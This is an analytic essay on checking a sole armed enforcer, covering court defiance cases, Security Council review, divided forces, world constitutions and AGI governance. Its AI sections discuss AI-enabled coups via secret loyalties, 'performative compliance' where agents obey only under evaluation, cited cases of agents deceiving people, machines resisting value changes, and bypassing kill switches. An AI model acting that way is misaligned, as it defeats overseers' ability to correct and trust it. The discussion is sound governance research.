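In May 1861, a month into the American Civil War, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland landowner and militia officer suspected of helping to destroy railway bridges. President Abraham Lincoln had authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge examine one's detention. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general in command, George Cadwalader, to bring Merryman to court. Cadwalader sent an aide to decline. Taney then sent a marshal to fetch Cadwalader for contempt, but the sentries did not let the marshal in.

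The marshal could have called on citizens to help him, but Taney accepted that the garrison would have beaten them. In *Ex parte Merryman*, he held that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, and he had the opinion delivered to Lincoln. In July Lincoln asked Congress whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted "lest that one be violated". The army handed Merryman over to the civil authorities that month, and no court ever tried him. Congress authorised suspension in 1863.

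The defiance was public, but Taney had little support in the North. Four years earlier he had written the *Dred Scott* decision, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens. The officers also had a war to fight and a president who took responsibility for their orders. Taney never ordered Lincoln himself to do anything, so the case is better evidence of how a general responds to a court order than of how a president would.

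In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor who was demanding tapes of White House conversations. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. A third official carried out the dismissal, but after a public outcry Nixon agreed within three days to surrender the tapes that a court had ordered him to produce.

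The next prosecutor asked for recordings of 64 more conversations. On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 against Nixon in *United States v. Nixon*, and that evening his lawyer announced that he would comply. One of the tapes showed him approving a plan to obstruct the FBI's investigation of the Watergate break-in, and he resigned on 9 August. Vanberg's conditions held in this case. The order named particular objects, so anyone could see whether Nixon had handed them over. Three of the justices who ruled against him were his own appointees, which made it hard to call the decision partisan, and the House was already preparing to impeach him. But the order required no soldier to disobey his commander, so it was a weaker test of the court's power than a dispute over control of the army would have been.

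Disputes since 2025 have been more about evading court orders than openly refusing to obey them. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the Trump administration from deporting a group of Venezuelan men to El Salvador under an eighteenth-century law. AP (2026) reports that two planeloads of men covered by the order were flown there anyway and locked up in a notorious prison. The Supreme Court later overturned the order (Washington Examiner, *Appeals court shuts down Boasberg contempt inquiry into Trump administration*, 2026), but officials have to obey an order until a higher court lifts it. In April 2025 Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt.

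More than a year later, Boasberg still had not questioned the officials under oath. Cole (2026), in *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials*, reports that appeals judges stopped the inquiry, let it resume in November 2025, and ordered it to end in April 2026. The two judges in the majority, both Trump appointees, relied on the wording of Boasberg's written order. He had told officials at the hearing to turn the planes around, but the order did not mention handing the men to El Salvador. Judge Michelle Childs dissented, objecting that any litigant could now escape contempt by offering a preferred reading of an order before a court had made any findings.

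The full appeals court reheard the case on 29 September 2026. *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (News From The States, 2026) reported that most of the judges seemed inclined to let Boasberg continue his contempt investigation. AP reported that they gave no date for a ruling. The government's lawyer argued that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job. But federal prosecutors work for the president, as do the marshals who enforce court orders. A judge can appoint an outside prosecutor if the Justice Department declines a contempt case, but the president can pardon anyone that prosecutor convicts.

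One of the witnesses Boasberg wanted was Erez Reuveni, a former Justice Department lawyer. Reuveni alleges that a senior official told colleagues in March 2025 that the administration intended to ignore court orders. The department had dismissed him after he admitted in court that it had deported another man by mistake. His experience shows that an official who refuses alone can lose his job when his superiors stay in power.

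Other judges have gone further. Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt* (2026), relying on a Politico reporter, says that on 25 September 2026 a judge appointed by Trump found the administration in contempt for deporting the same young asylum seeker to El Salvador twice, the second time despite three court orders. Boyle (2026) reports in *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case* that in October a Pennsylvania judge held three senior officials in civil contempt. Immigration officers had rearrested a man whom a court had released, and the government then repeatedly failed to supply information about the arrest. Civil contempt can pressure officials until they comply, and a president cannot pardon it.

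Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley (2026), in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)*, document conduct that has led judges to stop presuming that officials act properly. Their list of cases can't show how often the government complies overall, and Carrubba and Gabel's example shows that even that rate would be misleading. The government has mostly appealed and argued over what orders mean, without claiming a general right to ignore judges. That restraint suggests open defiance still has consequences. For a court facing the only armed body in the world, the more useful lesson may be to write orders that name the site, the act and the hour, and that apply to the officers on the spot as well as their director.

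### Courts that reviewed the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council is the only world body with legal power to order enforcement against almost any state. It can impose binding sanctions and authorise war, although any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The UN Charter does not expressly let any court review the Council's decisions, but three disputes tested whether judges could.

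In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya went to the International Court of Justice in March 1992, claiming a right under an aviation treaty to try the men itself. Three days after the first hearings ended, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. The judges then voted 11 to 5 to refuse Libya's request for protection, because its duty to obey the Council appeared to override its treaty rights. They left open whether the Council's resolution was valid.

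In 1998 the International Court of Justice ruled that Libya's case over the Lockerbie bombing could go ahead, rejecting an argument that Security Council resolutions had ended it. A few months later, African governments announced that they would stop applying some of the sanctions on Libya unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. Both accepted that August. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999 for trial by Scottish judges in the Netherlands, and the parties dropped the case in 2003, before the court had decided whether it could overrule the Council. The 1998 ruling may have added pressure, but the threat to the sanctions probably mattered more.

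In the *Tadić* decision of 1995, judges claimed more power over the Security Council but disrupted its work less. The Council had created a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and the first defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no authority to do that. The trial judges said they could not review the Council. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that a court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction and that the Charter does not leave the Council "unbound by law". They then found that the Council had acted lawfully, so the trial continued. Judges can safely establish a power of review by ruling in favour of the body they review, but *Tadić* is no evidence that the Council would have obeyed if it had lost.

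In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people with alleged links to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. He had no chance to see or answer the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's measure against him because it violated his rights to a hearing and to property. The court said it was reviewing only European law, not the Council's resolution. But the resolution would have no effect in Europe if the EU could not lawfully freeze his money. The court gave the EU three months to correct the fault, and the EU sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again.

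A lower EU court annulled the new listing in 2010. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that result and required judges to check that at least one of the stated reasons was adequately supported by facts. By then the UN had removed Kadi from its list. The Council had also created an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal, and from 2011 her recommendation to remove a name took effect unless the whole committee opposed it or a member referred the case to the Council.

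European judges could bring about this change because the Council has no banks or police of its own and relies on states, which answer to courts, to freeze the money. If member states had to carry out part of each of the example authority's orders, their judges could delay an unlawful order in the same way, though they could also protect a weapons maker in their own country. If the founders gave the service everything it needs to act alone, they would lose this check.

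### When the soldiers are machines

Every court in these cases relied on people to carry out an order or to resist one. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could free leaders from relying on people, a danger Alexander also saw. Leaders could deploy an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard to detect. A small group could also have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking, and use them to prepare a coup.

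Davidson and colleagues describe a risk that has not materialized. They recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the strongest systems, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. A court could enforce some of these rules before a seizure of power, but afterward no officer would be able to carry out its judgments. The plotters might also lose control. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that they would have to trust the machines to seize power for them, which would make it easier for a system with its own aims to take power instead.

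One response is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should serve their principals only within the law and refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal language. The law would place duties directly on the agents without necessarily giving them the rights of persons. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), adds that governments should verify this obedience before giving such agents any power.

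In the example authority, the judges once cut an order from nine vessels to four, though the service was still physically able to destroy all nine. Law-following machines would destroy four and refuse to destroy the rest, so the court would no longer depend on a brave officer to uphold its ruling.

This works only if the machines behave as they did in testing. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent appears to follow the law during evaluation but stops complying once oversight weakens. The paper cites experiments in which AI agents deceived people and broke explicit prohibitions. A machine that does follow the law could still do wrong if its commander gave it false evidence or a forged judgment.

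A duty to follow the law does not settle who decides what the law is. In El Salvador in 2021, the assembly voted to remove the constitutional judges, and the judges ruled that the removal was void. Law-following police would have had to choose between the two. Police who always obeyed whoever sat on the court would come under the control of any bloc that controlled judicial appointments, while police who interpreted the constitution for themselves would take over the role of the country's highest court.

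Alexander's proposal goes further in that direction, with soldiers who believe in democracy itself. He calls it "Kemalist" after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The Turkish army came to see itself as the republic's guardian and overthrew elected governments in the republic's name in 1960 and 1980. Machines with similar convictions might resist a coup carried out through legal procedures, which law-following machines might not resist, but they might also remove a government they had misjudged. Founders could reduce this danger by building soldiers that may refuse an order but never act without one.

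### Who sets the machines' values

One objection is that whoever writes the machines' values, or can change them later, holds the real power. One team could change the values of a whole machine army in an afternoon. No general can change human soldiers' beliefs that quickly, because those beliefs come from families, schools and churches as well as from instructors.

Copies of one system may all refuse an unlawful order or all obey it. Suppose an unlawful operation needs fifty people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose it. The chance that at least one refuses is more than 99%, since 0.9^50 is about 0.005. If the fifty are instead copies of one system that all decide alike, the chance of any refusal is still only 10%. But if their makers raise that chance to 99%, all fifty will refuse together 99% of the time, without the fear of standing alone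 that holds back human officers. Whether the machines are safer than people therefore depends on how well their makers instilled values in them and on who can alter those values.

Founders can treat a change of values like an amendment to the charter. The service would need approval from both the assembly and the court, outside experts would test the change, and it would take effect only after a public delay. The same three branches could still conspire, as with Alexander's three keys. But these checks would do less harm here than they would on each order, because a new version of the machines can usually wait for months of inspection, while an order to stop a virus may have to go out within the hour.

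Even so, each update gives a plotter another chance to plant a hidden loyalty. If every update had an independent 1% chance of carrying one past the inspectors, the chance of at least one getting through in ten years would be about 70% with monthly updates and about 10% with yearly updates. But with yearly updates, honest mistakes would stay in the machines for longer.

Founders could go further and build machines that resist any change to their loyalties. That would defeat a plotter who controls the updates, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a value the makers got wrong. The makers of the first version are unlikely to get everything right, so permanent values would be a bad choice for a body that nobody else can stop. The objection therefore holds in part, because someone must keep the power to change the machines, and careful rules can only divide that power and slow its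 use.

If no machine will destroy a plant without a valid judgment, the judges hold something close to the power of the sword, which Hamilton said courts lacked. He also warned that liberty would have everything to fear from a union between the judges and either of the other branches. The enforcer's founders might therefore let the court stop the machines but never start them, so that anyone who captured the court could remove a restraint on the machines but would not gain the power to launch them.

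## Dividing the armed force, in real states and in drafts of world constitutions

If the commander of the only force ignores an order to stop, a court needs someone who can make him obey. Founders could try to provide such a person by dividing the force. Montesquieu thought an army in several parts was safer for liberty, while Locke feared that the parts would fight each other. Rulers have since divided their forces many times, usually to protect themselves from their own soldiers.

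### Rival forces in one state

A ruler who fears his army can keep a second armed body outside its chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a heavily armed police force. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. If the army turns on the ruler, he hopes the second force will fight it.

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin (2018) tested whether the practice works. Reliable records of such forces were scarce, so she compiled her own from more than 2,200 government documents, plotters' memoirs, news stories and other sources. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) presents the data, which cover 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and show who supervised, staffed and equipped each force and where it was deployed. She also studied sixteen coup attempts in detail, of which twelve failed and four succeeded, according to The Strategy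 Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her 2020 book.

Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, but attempts against rulers who counterbalance succeed less often. Yet these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force makes an attempt more likely in the following year.

De Bruin considered two ways a second force might defeat a coup. Leaders of separate forces seldom meet, so plotters may find it hard to agree on a plan. Members of the second force may also resist because they expect the new rulers to demote or disband them. In the sixteen cases, this fear mattered much more than the difficulty of planning. One case was Kenya, where air force men seized the radio station in August 1982 and announced that they had taken power. The General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, helped loyal soldiers defeat them.

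De Bruin thinks new forces provoke coup attempts because soldiers resent their rivals. But rulers who already expect a coup are also the most likely to create such forces, and she acknowledges that she cannot rule out this explanation with her data. The kind of force may also matter, since more attempts followed the creation of militias and intelligence services, but she found no statistically significant link for presidential guards or militarized police. Leaders in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who had created a presidential guard, and Modibo Keita of Mali, who had relied on a militia. Ghana's experience suggests that guards can also cause resentment, but four countries are too few to show whether the kind of force matters.

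Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, who also reviewed the book, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted to see how the finding about coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing.

A second force may make coups less likely to succeed without making the ruler any safer, if it also provokes more attempts. Suppose soldiers attempt a coup in 4% of years and half of their attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2% chance of being overthrown each year. If a new guard raises the chance of an attempt to 6% and cuts the success rate to a third, that chance is still 2%, but the chance of a failed attempt doubles from 2% to 4% a year.

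Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but they can when they meet resistance, and De Bruin found that an armed counterweight raises the risk. She compares two coup attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. Locke's fear was therefore reasonable, though a divided force can also do what Montesquieu hoped.

A divided force may also fight badly. Iraq's prime minister Nouri al-Maliki split up and politicized his security forces to protect himself from a coup, and they then performed poorly against the Islamic State. According to Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches, she considered his choice rational because a coup is so dangerous to a leader personally. Fighting badly would probably do less harm to a single enforcer, which has no foreign army to fight. But two services that kept intelligence from each other might both miss a weapons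 laboratory.

These rulers were protecting themselves, whereas founders want to protect everyone else. De Bruin's *6+1 Questions* (2021) explains that her book covers traditional military coups and leaves out those in which leaders seize extra power while in office. The director of the example authority might do that. If he commanded both the inspectors and a separate guard, the division would protect him from mutinous officers and make him harder to remove. A second force would check him only if it answered to someone else, such as the assembly, and had its own pay and recruits. Its members would also need good reason to expect that a director who seized power would disband them.

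Founders have an advantage over most rulers because they can create both forces on the same day, before either has privileges to lose. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research showing that the timing of such measures is essential to their success.

### Two keys and a coded lock

Founders can also divide control of a single weapon so that nobody can use it alone. The US Air Force applies this rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may work on one unless a second trained person is present who knows enough to notice a wrong step. In the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers check an incoming order against sealed codes and turn their keys together, using switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second launch centre must also send its command before the missiles launch.

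In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. The crew at the site cannot arm a locked weapon until someone higher up, at another location, sends the code. Later versions of the lock disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

Both measures guard against a deranged officer, and the locks also protect against a thief or an ally who seizes a bomb. Suppose one officer in a thousand would fire without orders. If the air force pairs officers at random, only about one pair in a million will have two such officers. The risk would be higher if friends could arrange to serve together, or if one officer could persuade the other.

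Neither measure protects against an order from the top. The codes verify that an order is genuine, not that it is wise, and an American president can give one alone. One unwilling officer can still stop a pair from launching, so if each independently had a 10% chance of refusing, the pair would fail to fire 19% of the time. But the Air Force wants its missiles to launch when the president orders it, so other launch centres can fire a squadron's missiles if one crew does not.

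The example authority could give the codes to its judges instead of its commander. When the court cut the order from nine vessels to four, it would release codes for four demolition charges, and the rest would stay locked. This suits a force that depends on a few special devices. It would do little to control rifles and trucks, which are enough to hold a building. The service would also keep the locked devices, and its engineers might eventually bypass the locks or build devices without them.

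### The Chamber of Guardians

Drafters of world constitutions have mostly kept the armed force whole and divided control over it. In November 1945, three months after the atomic bombings of Japan, a committee under Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, began to write a constitution for a federal world republic. The resulting *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) would require governments to surrender their arms to the republic.

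A seven-member Chamber of Guardians, chaired by the world president, has exclusive control of the republic's forces. The 99-member legislature, called the Council, meets with the high court to elect six Council members as the other Guardians, for three-year terms. No serving officer may be a Guardian, and at most two of the seven may come from any one of nine world regions. A former president also attends and may speak but not vote.

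The Council controls the money, but it votes on the defence budget for the Guardians' whole term at the start of that term, so if it falls out with them later, it has already granted the funds. Council members may question the Guardians about general policy, but normally no vote may follow. The Guardians' decisions on technical and strategic matters are final, and they may keep them secret. They could easily claim that whether to halt an operation is a strategic matter.

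A Grand Tribunal of sixty justices hears disputes, and an elected Tribune of the People can bring cases to defend people's rights. But the president who chairs the Guardians is also the chief justice. He may not judge his own impeachment or his conflicts with the Council. He appoints the justices, and although the Council can veto an appointment by a two-thirds majority, he can override the veto if two thirds of the sitting justices support him.

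Removing the president requires the votes of three quarters of the Council and three quarters of the Tribunal, so sixteen justices can block it. Twelve justices finish their terms every three years and the president serves for six, so he will normally appoint at least 24 before he leaves, more than enough to block his removal if they stay loyal.

The other Guardians are as hard to impeach, but any of them must give up his seat if a majority of the Chamber expects an imminent revolt in his home region, unless all the others vote to keep him. Four Guardians could use this rule to remove a dissenter, although the Council and the Tribunal would choose his replacement.

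The Chamber is a serious check on a president who wants to act alone, since he has only one vote in seven. If he can persuade three other Guardians, the remaining checks are weak. The member states keep their own militias, but the Guardians decide how large and well equipped these may be.

### National quotas and a world police

Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, relied more on mixing soldiers of different nationalities. In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), they proposed that every nation disarm in stages while the United Nations built up a standing Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 volunteers. Nationals of any one country could make up at most 3% of it. An Executive Council would direct the force. The General Assembly would elect the council and could dismiss it, and no country would have a veto.

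In a force of 300,000, the quota allows at most 9,000 soldiers from any one country, so recruits must come from at least 34 countries. Three countries acting together could supply no more than 9% of the soldiers. This makes it hard for a great power to take over the force through its own nationals.

The quota protects less well against a commander whom soldiers of every nationality obey. It might even help him, because soldiers with no common language would find it harder to organise a refusal. If soldiers from the same country served together, thousands could refuse at once, but they might also refuse lawful orders that hurt their own country.

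The *Constitution for the Federation of Earth*, which a private assembly of world federalists adopted in 1977 and amended in 1991, provides for no army. Five World Attorneys General and a group of regional attorneys are in charge of enforcement and direct a world police. The police arrest individuals who break world law and carry only the weapons they need to do so. The attorneys answer to a world parliament, which can remove them.

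This arrangement lets the same officials prosecute people and command the police who arrest them, which leaves much of the job of checking those officials to the courts. An attorney general who abused this power would have few means of conquering anyone, and national police could resist him. But the weakness that makes the police less dangerous would also make them less able to enforce the law against a government that had secretly kept its army. The draft would abolish national armies to prevent this, which works only if every state complies or someone can force the holdouts to disarm.

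### Plans for controlling advanced AI

Recent proposals for AI mostly concern laboratories and computers instead of soldiers. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, divides the work among three international bodies. A commission sets and oversees limits on AI development, a joint laboratory does advanced research under strict controls, and a tribunal settles disputes. The plan leaves most enforcement to member states, which can use their own laws and sanctions, so none of the three bodies starts with a force to misuse. But if the laboratory built an AI far more capable than anyone else's, its staff might no longer need to fear the member states.

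MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. MacAskill assumes that the United States would not otherwise join. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI and when to deploy it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. He suggests nine founders, so six would have to agree.

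The two-thirds vote could be weaker than it looks. Countries vote in proportion to their shares in the project, while companies may buy shares but may not vote. If companies bought all of the 23% offered to later investors, countries would hold the other 77%. The United States would then have 52/77 of the voting shares, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. Unless the treaty fixed its share of the votes at 52%, only the need for five other founders would restrain it.

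The plan also gives the founders some physical control. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts of them so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

Cryptographers already know how to divide a key this way. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a point on a hidden curve, and each holder receives a different point. Suppose the key is 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The curve can be the line y = 7 + 3x, with holders receiving the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, which meets the vertical axis at 7. Many lines pass through a single point, so one holder can't work out the key alone. To require six holders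 out of nine, the curve is a polynomial of degree five, which takes six points to determine. Real systems use a special arithmetic so that five points reveal nothing about the key.

Splitting the key protects the weights in storage, but the computers normally have to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the building might then copy them. American soldiers could also disconnect the kill switches in the data centres on their own soil. The other founders could shut down the data centres elsewhere and withhold chips and chipmaking machines, but this might come too late if the American half was already running a superintelligence. A switch that any founder can use also creates a risk of needless shutdowns. If each of nine founders had an independent 2% chance a year of using it without good reason, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be about 17% a year.

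*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes internal checks for an AGI project under the US government alone. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model or widen what an existing one may do. Internal auditors would examine how the project manages its risks. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. A worker with safety concerns could ask for a formal decision through a representative who kept the worker's name secret.

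One of her models for urgent warnings is CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. A project that copied this system would have to prevent its director from controlling transmission, or he could hold back warnings about himself.

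### If the commander refuses to stop

The last column of the table shows who could act, and with what, if the commander in each design ignored a lawful order to stop.

| Design | Who commands | Who pays | Who judges | Who can act, and with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchins and colleagues | Seven Guardians | The Council, for three years at a time | A Grand Tribunal and a Supreme Court | The Council and Tribunal, with a vote to remove him; states, with small militias |
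| Clark and Sohn | An Executive Council | Member nations, through the UN | The International Court of Justice | The General Assembly, with a vote; soldiers, by refusing |
| Federation of Earth | Five attorneys general | The world parliament | World courts | Parliament, with a vote; national police, against lightly armed officers |
| *A Narrow Path* | No central force | Member states | A tribunal | Member states, with laws and sanctions |
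| Forethought | A board of governments, with an American majority | Members, by investing | Experts, on whether AGI has arrived | Founders, with kill switches, parts of the weights and chip supplies |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Project leaders under a board | The US government | The board, with advice from auditors | The board, with its legal authority; technical staff, by pausing work |

The three designs that include soldiers or police rely mainly on a vote to remove the commander. Soldiers can learn from such a vote that he no longer has the right to command them, but it works only if enough of them act on it. Clark and Sohn's quotas make one country less likely to control those soldiers, but don't make the soldiers more willing to disobey the commander. The Federation of Earth draft goes further by giving the commander less to fight with, which also weakens enforcement.

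The kill switch depends least on help from the people under the commander, provided that he cannot disconnect it. Founders could make it harder to defeat by reversing it, so that the machines run only while they keep receiving signals from several members. Cutting the line would then stop the machines. If the machines needed signals from six of nine members, and each signal independently failed on 2% of days, they would stop by accident on only about one day in 54,000. But any four members could withhold their signals to stop the enforcer while they built a forbidden weapon, and the service's engineers might find a way to keep the machines running without the signals.

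A small second force could guard the places where engineers can alter the machines. It would not have to defeat the service in battle, which should reduce the risk of civil war that De Bruin found with armed counterweights. If the guards answered to the assembly and expected to lose their posts under a director who seized power, they would have a reason to resist him. The service might still overrun them, but it would have to do so openly, and its officers would be unlikely to mistake the attack for an ordinary inspection.

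## Emergency powers and the cost of waiting

Requiring votes, multiple keys or second signatures takes time, and a weapon may cause harm while officials are still completing these checks. Most constitutions let someone act quickly in an emergency and answer for it later, which gives that person a reason to claim that there is an emergency. Founders therefore have to decide how long the authority can safely wait before acting, and who may declare an emergency.

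### How long a review can take

Suppose the example authority receives alarms about hidden weapons, and one in ten is false. If the service strikes at every alarm, 10% of its strikes are wrongful. Court review would cut that to 3%, but while the judges deliberate, each real weapon has about a 1% chance per hour of causing harm. Suppose also that a wrongful strike is as harmful as a missed threat, and that each counts as 1 unit of harm.

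The review saves 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07 per alarm. The chance that a real weapon does its harm within t hours is 1 − e^(−0.01t), so waiting costs 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.01t)) per alarm. The saving and the cost are equal when

t = −ln(1 − 0.07/0.9) / 0.01 ≈ 8.1 hours

A review therefore pays if it takes less than about eight hours. More generally, let p be the share of alarms that are real, g the share of cases in which the review prevents a wrongful strike, c the cost of a wrongful strike compared with a missed threat, and r the hourly rate of harm. The limit is then −ln(1 − cg/p) / r. It falls in proportion as the rate rises:

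| Rate of harm | A review pays if it is shorter than |
|---|---|
| 0.01% an hour | 34 days |
| 0.1% an hour | 3.4 days |
| 1% an hour | 8.1 hours |
| 10% an hour | 49 minutes |

The limit also depends on the share of alarms that are real. If only half were real and the review still caught 70% of the false ones, the limit at 1% an hour would rise from eight hours to five days. If cg is at least as large as p, the formula gives no limit, because the review prevents at least as much harm as all the real threats could do.

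A review stops being worthwhile at eight hours, and even below that limit a shorter one may be better. A six-hour review that cuts wrongful strikes to 3% gains about 0.018 per alarm after subtracting the losses from waiting, while a two-hour review that cuts them only to 5% gains about 0.032.

The calculation assumes that the judges never block a strike against a real weapon. If they blocked one in 2% of all cases, the limit would fall to about six hours, and at 7%, even an instant review would gain nothing.

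The service would supply most of these numbers, and it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. If it claimed a rate of 10% an hour when the true rate was 1%, a two-hour review would look too slow even though it was well within the real limit. The court could keep its own record of past alarms, which would show how many were real. Estimating how soon a weapon would have gone off is harder, because a successful strike destroys much of the evidence.

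### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic normally shared its highest office between two consuls, who could block each other. In a crisis it could put one man in charge. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman describes the process in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The Senate proposed a dictatorship, and one or both of the consuls chose the dictator. Because a consul could not choose himself, he would be handing power to someone else and had no reason to agree unless the danger was serious.

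A Roman dictator received a task, usually to fight a foreign enemy or put down an uprising, and could serve for at most six months. He had wide military and police powers, including power over life and death. But he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. Rome named about ninety dictators in three centuries, and according to Ackerman none stayed beyond his term or used his powers to name another dictator at the end of it.

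Scholars disagree about what restrained Roman dictators. *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, a New Rambler review of a book by Benjamin Straumann, presents the dictatorship as an office subject to constitutional law. Lukas van den Berge, in *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, argues that informal restraints did more than legal ones. If he is right, founders who copied the six-month limit into a charter would get only part of what made it work in Rome, where a dictator would soon be an ordinary senator again, among men who might one day be dictators themselves.

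The Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. According to *Dictatorship*, by the German jurist Carl Schmitt (1926), from 133 BC the Senate instead responded to enemies at home with a decree calling on the consuls to protect the state. The consuls took this as permission to act without legal limits against citizens they considered enemies. The decree appointed no new officer and set no date for handing the powers back.

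Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title of dictator in 82 BC, after winning a civil war and taking Rome with his army. A special law gave him the office. According to *Kriisihallinnon poliittinen teoria*, a Finnish work on the theory of crisis government, his task was to make laws and change the constitution, and he had no time limit. He gave up the office voluntarily within about three years. Julius Caesar first became dictator in 49 BC, also during a civil war, and held the office three times before becoming dictator for life in 44 BC.

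Sulla and Caesar kept the title of dictator but removed the rules that had made the office safe. Neither needed a willing consul to choose him, because each had an army loyal to him. Sulla's task also included rewriting the rules that should have limited him. A charter can forbid the enforcer to amend it during an emergency, but Rome's experience suggests that this would not stop a commander whose troops obeyed him over the law.

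### Who declares the emergency

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino drew from Rome the general principle that whoever declares an emergency should not wield its powers. They contrast the Roman model with a modern one, in which the legislature gives the executive extra powers by ordinary law and then monitors their use. The Niskanen Center quotes their observation that unstable democracies use emergency powers far more than stable ones, often to protect the government from its opponents.

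In the example authority, the service could ask for emergency powers, and the assembly or the court would decide whether to grant them. That body must be able to decide within the time the delay calculation allows. More than a hundred delegates could not meet within an hour, but a small panel on permanent duty could. If the panel took half an hour, the loss from waiting would be only about 0.0045 per alarm at a rate of 1% an hour. But a small panel is easier to bribe or frighten than a full assembly, so its approval should last only until the assembly can meet.

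### Ackerman's rising majorities

Writing after the attacks of September 2001, Ackerman expected each later attack to produce repressive laws that would outlast the panic behind them. He thought a government should be able to take strong measures for a short time, including detaining people without the usual evidence, to reassure the public and prevent a second attack. The harder problem was making sure these measures ended.

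He proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive may act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature isn't in session. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. After about half a year, a little over a fifth of the legislators can therefore end the emergency by voting against an extension.

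Ackerman expected the later votes to affect the executive from the start, because a president who knows he will need his opponents' support has a reason to use his powers carefully. Legislators can also vote for the first extension, when the public is frightened, and oppose a later one without looking weak. But needing more votes also gives a president a stronger reason to hide mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties the chair and a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document. After the emergency, a similar committee would investigate and publish a report within a year. The government would also compensate people it had detained by mistake.

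South Africa's constitution already has a simple version of Ackerman's escalating majorities. A majority of the National Assembly can approve an emergency and extend it once for up to three months, but further extensions need 60%. Ackerman notes that 60% may not be enough. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in the 1999 election, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without votes from any other party. Under his rule, it would have needed allies once the threshold reached 70%.

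The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject much of the reasoning behind such restraints. Their *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) criticised the view that judges should enforce the constitution as strictly in an emergency as at other times. Posner and Vermeule (2004) added that people who accept less liberty after an attack may be responding sensibly to new information about danger. *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, also by the pair, argued that democracy is no more likely to fail in an emergency than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct its failures during one.

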